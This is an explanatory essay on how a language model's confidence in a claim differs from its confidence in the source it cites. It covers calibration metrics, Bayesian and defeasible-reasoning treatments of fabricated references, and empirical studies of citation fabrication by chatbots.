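# Confidence in a Claim and Confidence in Its Source

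## What a sourced answer asserts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of writing to generate text. When people use them to look things up, the models often attach a citation so that readers can check the answer. Either the statement or the citation can be wrong while the other is right, so a model's confidence in the statement and its confidence in the citation are separate quantities.

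The documentation for OpenAI's web search tool includes a sample request for the date when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, with a source. A model might reply:

> The Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 15 May 1889 (official website of the Eiffel Tower, "History").

A reader who accepts this answer whole accepts four assertions:

1. The claim is true. The claim is the sentence alone, apart from its citation.
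2. The source exists. The tower has an official website with a page of that name.
3. The source supports the claim. The date appears on the page, or follows from what does appear there.
4. The claim came from the source. The model took the date from that page and from nowhere else.

The last three can be called existence, support and origin. A fabricated citation names a source that does not exist. A misattribution names a real source that does not support the claim. A citation often only implies origin, since a writer may cite a book that confirms a date they learned years before.

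A sourced answer can identify its source correctly and still make a false claim. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Germain took first place, and the article cited as evidence a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking, as Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The page did contain the ranking, and since Germain had made it up, the chatbots can hardly have found it elsewhere.

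A claim can be sound even when the source cited for it does not exist. In a London housing case, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister for a homeless man argued that the council had failed to consider relevant evidence, and cited a 2019 case, *R (Ibrahim) v Waltham Forest*. The judge, Ritchie (2025), found that no such case exists, yet called the submission itself "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", according to Local Government Lawyer. It is unknown whether a language model wrote the passage. Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reported that the judge could make no finding on this because the barrister had not given sworn evidence. A source that does not exist cannot support a claim or be where the claim came from.

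Support would fail if the Eiffel Tower page gave only the month, May 1889, and the model filled in the day from memory. The date would be right and the model would have drawn on a real page, but a reader who opened the page could not confirm the 15th. Germain described cruder cases, in which the linked pages did not contain the information at all.

Only the claim about origin is false when a model writes the date from memory and then attaches a page that happens to agree. Reading the page does not reveal this. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) detected it by replacing a fact in the passages the model had received with a false variant and asking the question again. A model that relied on the passages would report the false value, so one that repeated the original value must have relied on memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims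 they could test this way came from memory.

### Memory and search

A language model can produce a citation in two ways. The first is from memory. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, picks one, and repeats. It writes citations the same way it writes other prose. After an author's surname it writes a likely initial, and after "Journal of" it writes a likely field. The result is an internal citation, meaning one the model produces without a search.

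Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi and three co-authors, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with journal, volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, though each part of the citation was a plausible continuation of the parts before it. The journal is real, and Niimi traced two of the surnames to one genuine study and the opening of the title to another.

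The same process produces accurate citations when a record appears often enough in the training text. Niimi had the model produce 100 records in computer science and compared those that matched real papers with the true details. The match improved with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. Niimi tested only one model on a small sample, and used citation counts as a proxy because he could not observe how often a record occurs in the training text. Still, the result explains why a fabricated citation looks just like a correct one, since the model produces both by the same procedure and in the same format.

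The second route gives the model documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counts 126 approaches that use outside documents, against 25 that rely on the model's memory. Of the 126, 58% search first and then write, as most retrieval-augmented generation does. In 20% the user supplies the documents, in 18% the system writes first and looks for sources afterwards, and in 4% the model searches as it writes. If a system writes a sentence first and finds the source later, the source may well support the claim, but the claim cannot have come from it unless the same text was also in the training data.

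Current products may answer one question from memory and the next from the web. With OpenAI's tool, for example, the model decides from the request whether to search. When it searches, the citations in the text cover only the most relevant pages. A separate field lists every page the model consulted, and this list is often longer, so a page can shape an answer without being cited.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a stricter method for documents that the user supplies. Software splits each document into sentences, the model writes pointers to the sentences it is citing, and the software turns the pointers into exact quotations. An earlier version of the documentation said the results are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". Nobody then needs to estimate the probability that a quoted passage exists. The passage may still fail to support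 the claim, or may itself be false. A user who supplied Germain's article, for example, would get an exact quotation of a false claim about hot dogs.

### How to score a confidence

Truth confidence is the probability a model assigns to a claim being true. Source confidence is the probability it assigns to the cited source existing and supporting the claim. Either may take the form of words, a number, or an internal signal such as token probabilities. In their September 2026 position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these forms are not interchangeable. A model's token probabilities can match how often it is right even when its stated percentages do not.

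Calibration and discrimination make a confidence signal useful. Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often its claims are true, so 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability are true. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right items above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level.

In an invented example, a model gives ten answers, five with 80% confidence and five with 40%. Four of the first five claims are true and two of the second five are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these answers.

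Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from that ideal. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the ten answers, the gaps |0.8 − 0.8| and |0.4 − 0.4| are both 0, so the ECE is 0. If the model had given confidences of 90% and 60% instead, the gaps would be 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE would be 0.15.

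The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (q − y)²

A true claim given 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, and a false one gets 0.64. At 40%, a true claim gets 0.36 and a false one 0.16. The total is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 2.00, and the score is the average over the ten claims, 0.20. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. If a claim has probability p of being true, a model that gives it q gets an average penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q equals p, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule.

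AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the false claim has the higher confidence in 2, which gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. An uninformative signal scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

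Either ECE or AUROC can get worse while the other stays the same. If the model lowered every confidence by 30 points, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 while its ECE rose from 0 to 0.30. If it gave 60% to all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, because six of the ten are true, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found something close to this second case in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Many instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) put nearly all their probability on one option whatever the question. When this near-constant confidence happens to be close to the model's average accuracy, the ECE is low even though the confidence does little to separate true answers from false ones.

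### What "how confident are you?" leaves open

All three measures need a decision about what counts as correct. In a typical prompt, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model rates the chance that its answer is right on a scale from 0 to 100. The meaning of "right" is clear enough for a question with one short answer, but ambiguous when the answer also cites a source. Suppose the evidence available to the model warrants 97% confidence in the Eiffel Tower date and 60% confidence that the named page exists and contains it. Then an honest rating would be 97 for the claim, 60 for the source, and at most 60 for both together. A user who sees 97 could easily apply it to the citation by mistake, because the prompt doesn't specify what the rating covers.

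*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) estimates one probability that a claim follows from the retrieved text and separate probabilities that it is true. In *Knowledization* (2026), Jiao, Ho and colleagues argue more generally that a single confidence score cannot substitute for support or for the attribution of a claim to its source, though much of their evidence comes from controlled simulations.

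The large calibration tests score answers. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, applied the Brier score to the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses to scientific and mathematical questions from up to 20 models, and judged each only by its multiple-choice option or final number. This let them check answers automatically at a scale no human panel could match, but it also means that a model could have attached an invented reference to every response without changing its score.

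The ten invented answers show how much such a test can miss. Suppose that each carried a citation, and that a reader who checks them finds a real and supporting source for two of the five answers at 80% and for two of the five at 40%. The same ten confidences now have two sets of scores:

| Outcome that counts as correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
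| The source exists and supports the claim | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

A test of the answers alone would show perfect calibration. When scored against the citations, however, the same confidence numbers rank good sources above bad ones no better than chance, and their Brier score is worse than a constant 50% would get. An evaluator can fix this by asking the model for a second number, its confidence in the source, and scoring that number against a check of the source.

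Measuring calibration for sources requires no new mathematics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the standard measures need only two inputs for each item, a confidence and a judgment of correctness. That judgment can be about a source as easily as a claim. They complain that developers have not adopted these measures. In the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found no calibration figures. Developers who do not publish calibration for answers are even less likely to publish it for sources.

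The paper also proposes attribution as a complement to calibration, so that users would know why to believe an output as well as when. It uses "attribution" narrowly, to mean identifying the training examples that most influenced an output, which is evidence about the output's origin. Attribution could show that the Eiffel Tower date was influenced by a thousand pages of training text without showing whether the one page in the citation exists.

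Confidence about origin can also be measured. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a simple test using pairs of words and six Gemma and Llama models. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model had to supply the second. Later in the conversation, the model had to identify who had supplied the second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. When the questions came after a whole block of pairs, the models correctly identified the source of about 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own. Their confidence depended mostly on which model was answering, and it had no reliable relation to accuracy once the researchers controlled for other factors.

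## How doubt about a source bears on the claim

When a reader looks up a reference and finds nothing, the citation has failed. Whether the reader should also reject the claim depends on how often true claims and good sources go together, and on what other reasons there are to believe the claim.

### A hundred sourced claims

Let T mean that a claim is true. Let V mean that its source is valid: it exists and supports the claim. A source that does not exist supports nothing, so the probability of V is a product:

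P(V) = P(exists) × P(supports, given that it exists)

If 80% of a model's citations name real sources, and 75% of those sources support the claim, then P(V) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Suppose that such a model produces 100 sourced claims, with these invented results:

| | Valid source | Bad source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| False claim | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

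Here P(T) = 0.85 and P(V) = 0.60. Of the 60 claims with a valid source, 55 are true, so P(T given V) = 0.92. Of the 40 with a bad source, 30 are true, so P(T given not V) = 0.75. A reader who is 85% confident in a claim should therefore drop to 75% after learning that its source is bad, or rise to 92% after learning that it is valid.

The drop occurs because bad sources are more common among false claims (10 of 15, or 67%) than among true ones (30 of 85, or 35%). If they were equally common in both groups, finding a bad source would be no evidence about the claim. Likewise, a reader who learns that a claim is false should lower their confidence in its source from 60% to 33%, since only 5 of the 15 false claims have a valid source.

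Suppose the model attaches a confidence of 85% to every answer. This is perfectly calibrated as confidence in the claims, but 25 points too high as confidence in the sources. Its expected Brier score on V is (0.85 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.3025, whereas a constant 60% would get 0.24.

Giving both numbers, 85% and 60%, removes that error but still does not settle how many answers are right on both counts. The figure cannot exceed 60, because only 60 answers have a valid source. It cannot be lower than 45, because there are only 15 false claims to place among those 60. P(T and V) can therefore lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, and the effect of a bad source changes completely over that range:

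| Answers right on both counts | P(T given V) | P(T given not V) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 55 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

At 51 the two are independent, and checking the source doesn't help the reader judge the claim. At 45 every claim with a bad source is true, so a fake reference should make the reader certain that the claim is true. A model could come close to this odd result by attaching careless references to common knowledge while taking its falsehoods from real web pages, such as Germain's hot dog ranking.

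Truth confidence can be high while source confidence is low, or the reverse, yet new information about one can still be a reason to change the other. The link between them is a third quantity that can't be determined from the first two. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* estimates truth with the same kind of sum, 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.85, with faithfulness to the retrieved text in place of V.

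### "The source is fake, so doubt the claim"

This argument sounds like a single step, but it needs several premises:

1. The cited source does not exist, or does not support the claim.
2. The reader's only reason to believe the claim was that the source supported it.
3. A person who loses their only reason for a belief should return to the confidence they would have had without it.
4. Without the citation, the claim would have been doubtful.

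Looking up the source settles only the first premise. Whether the second and fourth hold depends on the claim. Both fail for the opening date of the Eiffel Tower, because any encyclopedia confirms it, but they usually hold for the result of an obscure clinical trial, because the reader first heard of the trial from the model. Even then, the argument only removes a reason to believe the claim, without giving any reason to think it false.

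The philosopher John Pollock built a theory around this difference. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion even if the premises still hold. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, as a black swan is for "all swans are white". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In his example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, and the trustworthy Simon then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason to believe Herbert, but Herbert "might have accidentally gotten it right".

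Under Pollock's rule for combining arguments, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If a reader has both an encyclopedia and a fake reference for a widely known date, the encyclopedia still supports the date once the reference is discredited.

A fake reference differs from Simon's warning in that Simon does not deny that Herbert spoke. Someone reading a sourced answer reasons in two steps. They first infer from the model's citation that a page gives the date, and then infer from the page that the date is right. Discovering that the page does not exist rebuts the first conclusion. This removes the premise of the second step, but it is not evidence against the date.

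Undercutting can also begin before anyone checks a reference. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) simplifies Pollock's definition of an undercutter to a reason to doubt that the evidence would be there only if the conclusion were true. Language models write internal citations for false claims as fluently as for true ones, so a reader who knows this already has some reason to doubt that a citation guarantees the claim is true.

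The second premise faces a further difficulty, since people can be wrong about what their beliefs rest on. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, imagines a milk taster who judges milk mostly by smell but thinks she is going by taste. Someone she trusts tells her that she randomly hallucinates smells. Sturgeon holds that she may keep believing the milk is fine, and concludes that doubt about a source undercuts a belief only if the person thinks the belief rests on that source.

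McGrath accepts that the case is a problem for Pollock where beliefs rest directly on experience, but denies that it is one for inferred beliefs, which include a date inferred from a citation. He also distinguishes a third possibility, higher-order defeat, in which a person gains a reason to think that their belief has an unreliable basis, whatever its basis really is. A reader who learned the date at school but thinks it came from the fake page is in this position until they remember the lesson. A model's answer can have the same structure if the date came from training text but the model cited a page it never used. The failure of the page then does not affect the date's real basis.

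### How unreliable sources change a probability

Readers can use Pollock's account to work out which arguments have failed, but not how far to lower a probability. Bovens and Hartmann give a model for calculating how far to lower it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They assume that an instrument is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or worthless, and gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true.

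Let h be the probability of the hypothesis before any report, and r the probability that the instrument is reliable. If the report is directly about the hypothesis, a positive report raises the probability to

P(hypothesis given report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

In their full model, the source reports on a testable consequence of the hypothesis, not on the hypothesis itself. In their numerical example h, r and a are all 1/2, and the consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8. A positive report on the hypothesis itself would raise it to 3/4.

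The direct version also makes the argument about fake sources numerical. With r and a both at 0.5, claims of different initial plausibility change as follows:

| Before the report | After the report | Source's reliability after the report | After learning that the source is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Learning that the source is worthless returns each claim to its initial probability. The unlikely claim loses more than half of its probability, and the well-known one loses three percentage points. In this model, worthlessness is therefore purely an undercutter, since it removes the source's support for a claim without providing evidence against it.

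The reliability r differs from P(V) because a real source that supports a claim can still be wrong. Of the 100 claims, 5 are false despite having a valid source. Checking a citation shows that the report exists, but how much to believe it depends on r.

Bovens and Hartmann assume that, before any report arrives, the instrument's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. They call this plausible if the reasons for trusting the instrument have nothing to do with the hypothesis. The assumption looks doubtful for a language model that writes both a claim and its citation from memory. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduced famous papers far more accurately than obscure ones, and a model that has seen little about a subject may well get both the facts and the references wrong. Bad sources would then tend to accompany false claims, as they do in the 100-claim example, and a fake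 reference would lower confidence in a claim below its starting point.

Their model also applies to answers with several references. Two positive reports from independent instruments are better evidence than two from the same instrument when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of being reliable on a question, and if unreliable still produces a supporting reference 90% of the time. One reference raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 68%. A second from the same chatbot raises it only to 69%, because the chatbot would probably have produced it anyway. A second from an equally doubtful but independent source would raise it to 82%.

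The condition fails when an unreliable source seldom gives a positive report by accident. Repeated positive reports are then good evidence that the source is reliable, which can outweigh the benefit of independent sources. Bovens and Hartmann also found cases where a second positive report from the same instrument, about another consequence of the hypothesis, lowers confidence in the hypothesis. This happens mostly with instruments that are probably unreliable and tend to give positive reports.

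In a model by Olsson and Angere, a source can be anti-reliable, meaning that its word is evidence for the opposite of what it says. For example, a used-car dealer's praise for one car over another could be evidence that the other is better. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares this model with one by Bovens and Hartmann. An invented reference alone does not justify treating a source as anti-reliable, since in the 100-claim example, three quarters of the claims with bad sources are still true.

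### How people respond when a source fails

Collins and colleagues tested whether people use a source to judge a claim and also use a claim to judge its source. In one experiment, 99 participants rated how convincing they found claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", then rated them again after learning that a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict had made them. Reliable speakers raised belief in the claims and unreliable ones lowered it, which suggests that participants treated an unreliable speaker's assertion as evidence against the claim rather than as no evidence at all. Other participants rated the speakers, whose ratings rose after expected claims in both versions of the experiment but clearly fell after unexpected claims in only one.

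In a final experiment, participants found a neutral claim 0.64 points less convincing, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the person making it had previously said something unexpected rather than something expected. The effect is small, but participants had no proof that the unexpected claim was false and only found it unlikely.

People are worse at withdrawing belief after a source fails than at updating on new evidence. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) had participants guess whether a hidden "truth ball" was blue or yellow. Participants saw draws from a box that contained this ball and "noise balls", half of them blue and half yellow, but weren't told which kind each draw was. Later they either saw another draw or learned that an earlier one had been a noise ball. The experimenters designed the task so that learning a blue draw was noise should shift belief exactly as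 far as seeing a new yellow draw. On average, the retraction shifted belief about 50% less.

Their explanation is that a retraction is informative only indirectly. To use the news that the third draw was noise, a participant has to recall that the draw was blue and work out what they would have believed without it. Participants took longer over retractions, made more errors and gave more variable answers. Readers who discover a fake reference must likewise work out how confident they would have been if they had never seen it. The experiment deliberately left out politics, reputation and the effort of remembering, so it isolates the difficulty of the inference but can't show how great that difficulty is for chatbot answers.

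Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, compared something close to Pollock's two kinds of defeater. The 292 participants in their first experiment read invented news articles, including one in which a health researcher recommended a blood pressure drug for symptoms of menopause. In some versions a gynaecologist said the claim was false, and in others she said the researcher had not disclosed funding from the manufacturer. Discrediting the researcher reduced reliance on the claim, correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both reduced it most. That order is reasonable, since the drug could work even if the researcher had a conflict of interest. However, every version with a challenge also told readers to disregard the original information, so the conflict of interest alone may have had a smaller effect.

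It can be rational to keep some belief in a claim after it is retracted. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* treats a retraction as one testimony contradicting another, so the right response depends on how reliable each party seems. A reader who trusts the original source more than the person correcting it has reason to keep part of the belief. This defence does not apply to Gonçalves and colleagues' participants, who knew that the draw was noise, or to a reader who has searched the journal's own index and found that the article isn't there.

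### Fake references in finished work

Two conferences have reached opposite conclusions about what a fake reference means for the paper that contains it. After a company that makes AI-detection software found fake references in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the NeurIPS board replied that the papers' contents were "not necessarily invalidated". The board gave the example, printed in Fortune (2026), of an author who gives a language model a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted reference. If the model got the details wrong, the author's claims would not depend on those errors.

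The organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted, after human experts confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent works. ACL (2026) argued that a citation formally asserts a relationship between works, and that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. It added that invented references spread when later papers copy them.

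The positions conflict less than they seem to, because the NeurIPS board was addressing whether the results were true, while ACL was mainly enforcing a duty to check sources. An author can breach that duty in a paper whose claims are all true. ACL's remark about the whole document does bear on truth, because an author who did not check one reference may not have checked other things. The strength of that evidence depends on how the fake reference came about. A formatting error is weaker evidence of problems in the experiments than a literature review written without consulting the literature. Neither conference gave figures on whether results fail more often in papers with fake references, so the equivalent of P(T given not V) remains unknown.

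A report the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department led to a dispute about the second premise. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said staff had used generative AI at the end of the review to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. If so, the findings came first and did not rest on the fake references. The department that commissioned the report took this view, telling Accounting Times that the substance stood and the recommendations had not changed.

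Academics whose work appeared in the corrected source list were unconvinced. One of them, Boughey, said that the cited works did not support one of the statements and might support two others, though not specifically. She doubted that whoever wrote the statements had taken them from those works, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Replacing a fake reference with a real one ensures that the source exists, but whether it supports the claim still has to be checked. Adding the new source also doesn't make it the origin of a sentence that someone had already written.

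Chris Rudge, the researcher who found the errors, said nobody could trust the recommendations because the method behind the report was flawed, non-expert and originally undisclosed (PQ Magazine, *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*). This is higher-order defeat in McGrath's sense. His objection would apply even if every footnote were correct, and Deloitte's account of the formatting does not answer it.

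### Hard cases

A true claim with an invented reference is the simplest of the difficult cases. In the London housing dispute, the judge could find the barrister's submission reasonable because he could follow the argument without the fictitious precedent. In Pollock's terms, an undefeated argument remained. The submission still lost some support, because courts treat a precedent as authority as well as evidence. In such cases, the writer can keep the claim and either replace the invented reference with a real one or remove it.

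A citation can be accurate even when the paper it cites is wrong. The retracted *Lancet* study linking vaccines to autism exists and reports the link, so a model that cites it for the link should have high source confidence and very low truth confidence. The retraction changes r, the reliability of the source, but does not change V.

Gonçalves and colleagues mention an early study on whether personal contact changes opinions, which turned out to rest on fabricated data. A later experiment by Broockman and Kalla found real evidence for one of the study's main hypotheses. Someone who cites the first study for that hypothesis names a real source, reports it correctly and says something for which there is now good evidence, but the source itself provides no evidence. The scores on T and V can therefore both be high even when the reason given is worthless.

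A misattributed source may be silent on the claim or contradict it, and the two cases call for different responses. A silent source gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. A trustworthy source that contradicts the claim is also a rebutting defeater. If a claim starts at 85%, the source has a 90% chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5, a contradiction lowers the claim to about 23% in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If the source is silent, the model does not apply, because there is no report, and any drop has to come from what the error suggests about the writer. The 75% in the 100-claim example is an average over invented, silent and contradictory sources, so a reader who knows which of these they have found should not use it.

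A real quotation credited to the wrong person calls for a partial correction. Collins and colleagues distinguish testimony, where the source's endorsement is the evidence, from transmission, where the source passes on evidence from elsewhere, as a laboratory passes a test result to a doctor. The name hardly matters if the quotation sets out an argument or a calculation that readers can check, but it provides most of the evidence if the quotation gives an expert's opinion. Suppose a model credits a nurse with advice that came from a stranger, and that the nurse has a 90% chance of being reliable and the stranger 30%. With h and a at 0.5, correcting the name lowers confidence in the advice from 95% to 65%. Confidence stays above 50% because someone did give the advice, whereas an invented quotation would leave no testimony.

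Any doubt about a source applies equally to a claim about what that source says. "The court held that the agency had acted unlawfully", with a citation to the judgment, is true exactly when the judgment exists and says so. T and V are then the same event, so P(T) and P(V) must be equal, however plausible the holding sounds. Deloitte's invented court quotation was a claim of this kind. The statement that the court had said those words was false, even if the court would have agreed with them.

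A claim about what a source says often implies that what it says is true. "The court held that the agency acted unlawfully" reports a holding, but readers may also conclude that the agency did act unlawfully. Other evidence can support that conclusion even if the judgment turns out not to exist. Sometimes the citation is to a newspaper article about the judgment. If the article exists and reports this holding but is mistaken, the claim about the court is false even though the citation is accurate. The reader again needs two numbers, one for confidence in the claim and one for confidence in the source.

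## Whether the cited source exists

It is easier to check whether a cited source exists than whether it supports the claim, because publishers, libraries and web archives keep public, searchable records. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reported one of the first systematic counts of fabricated references. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year college courses, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. The 84 reviews contained 636 references.

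Walters and Wilder looked for each cited work in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and other databases. If an article seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched the reference or nearly did, so a reference with the wrong year or journal name could still count as real. By this standard, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's still had a substantive error, most often in the date or the volume and page numbers.

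The fabricated references looked credible. Only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to an invented journal. GPT-3.5 also attached links to 18% of its fabricated references but only 5% of its real ones.

### How title matching works and errs

Later studies automated the search. A program extracts the title from a reference, searches for it in one or more databases, and measures how closely the best result matches. Common databases are PubMed for biomedical papers, OpenAlex for scholarly works of all kinds, and Crossref, which registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers for articles. If the match is close enough, the program treats the reference as real.

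Studies set different thresholds for a match. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares only titles and requires a similarity of 0.9, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirms a reference that scores at least 80.

If a model gives the exact title of a real paper with the wrong authors and year, Xu and colleagues' test accepts the reference, while Naser's gives it 60 points and counts it as hallucinated. If the authors and year are right but two words of a ten-word title are wrong, Xu and colleagues' test would probably reject the reference, while Naser's confirms it. The wrong title and the true one share 8 of 12 distinct words, so Naser's test gives 40 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, for a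 total of 80.

A real work fails either test if the databases omit it or list it under another title. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automated checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had a title from a different version of the same study, and at least one had lost a word from its title ("Cite Unseen" became "Unseen").

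When a program flags a reference as invalid, the chance that it is right depends on how common fabricated references are in the material. Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 model-written references that their program had flagged, and 392 were invalid. They then ran the program on 2.2 million references in published papers. It flagged 2,530, of which only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were real works, and 490 pointed to websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. Most of these flags were wrong, even though the program flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the valid references, because valid references outnumbered invalid ones by about 3,000 to 1.

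Title matching can also miss fabrications, because invented references get into the databases. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication, even though other papers had cited them. Their own test accepts a title if there is consistent evidence that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that enough papers have cited could pass.

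Asking a language model whether a reference exists is a poor substitute for searching for it. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, worse than guessing, even with web search turned on. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna judge references without searching, and it caught 120 of 467 fakes. Their software caught 378 by retrieving database records and comparing them with the references field by field, using the model only for unclear cases. Each method wrongly flagged 54 of the 2,889 real references.

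### What models produce from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested how well models supply references for biomedical writing. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, including a DOI or PubMed number. The models came from eight developers and had no web search. Their 24,518 responses fell into four groups:

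| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Verifiable: the title matches a real paper and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match: the title is real, but no identifier leads to the paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated: the title matches no paper in four databases | 55.4% |
| Declined: the model refuses to give a reference | 1.7% |

A partly correct citation can look convincing whether a reader checks the title or the PubMed number. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper, so a reader who checked only that the number worked would have found a real article.

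Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. When a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%. The newest was released in May 2026, so the results predate the leading models of late 2026.

In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was a known fabrication. The models rarely reproduced it. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the fabricated originals, which suggests that the models were making up new references rather than repeating fabrications from their training text.

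Even when the paper was real, the models often got its authors wrong. Of the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. The models typically got the first author right and invented the rest. Checking only whether references exist would miss a large difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had almost the same share of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%.

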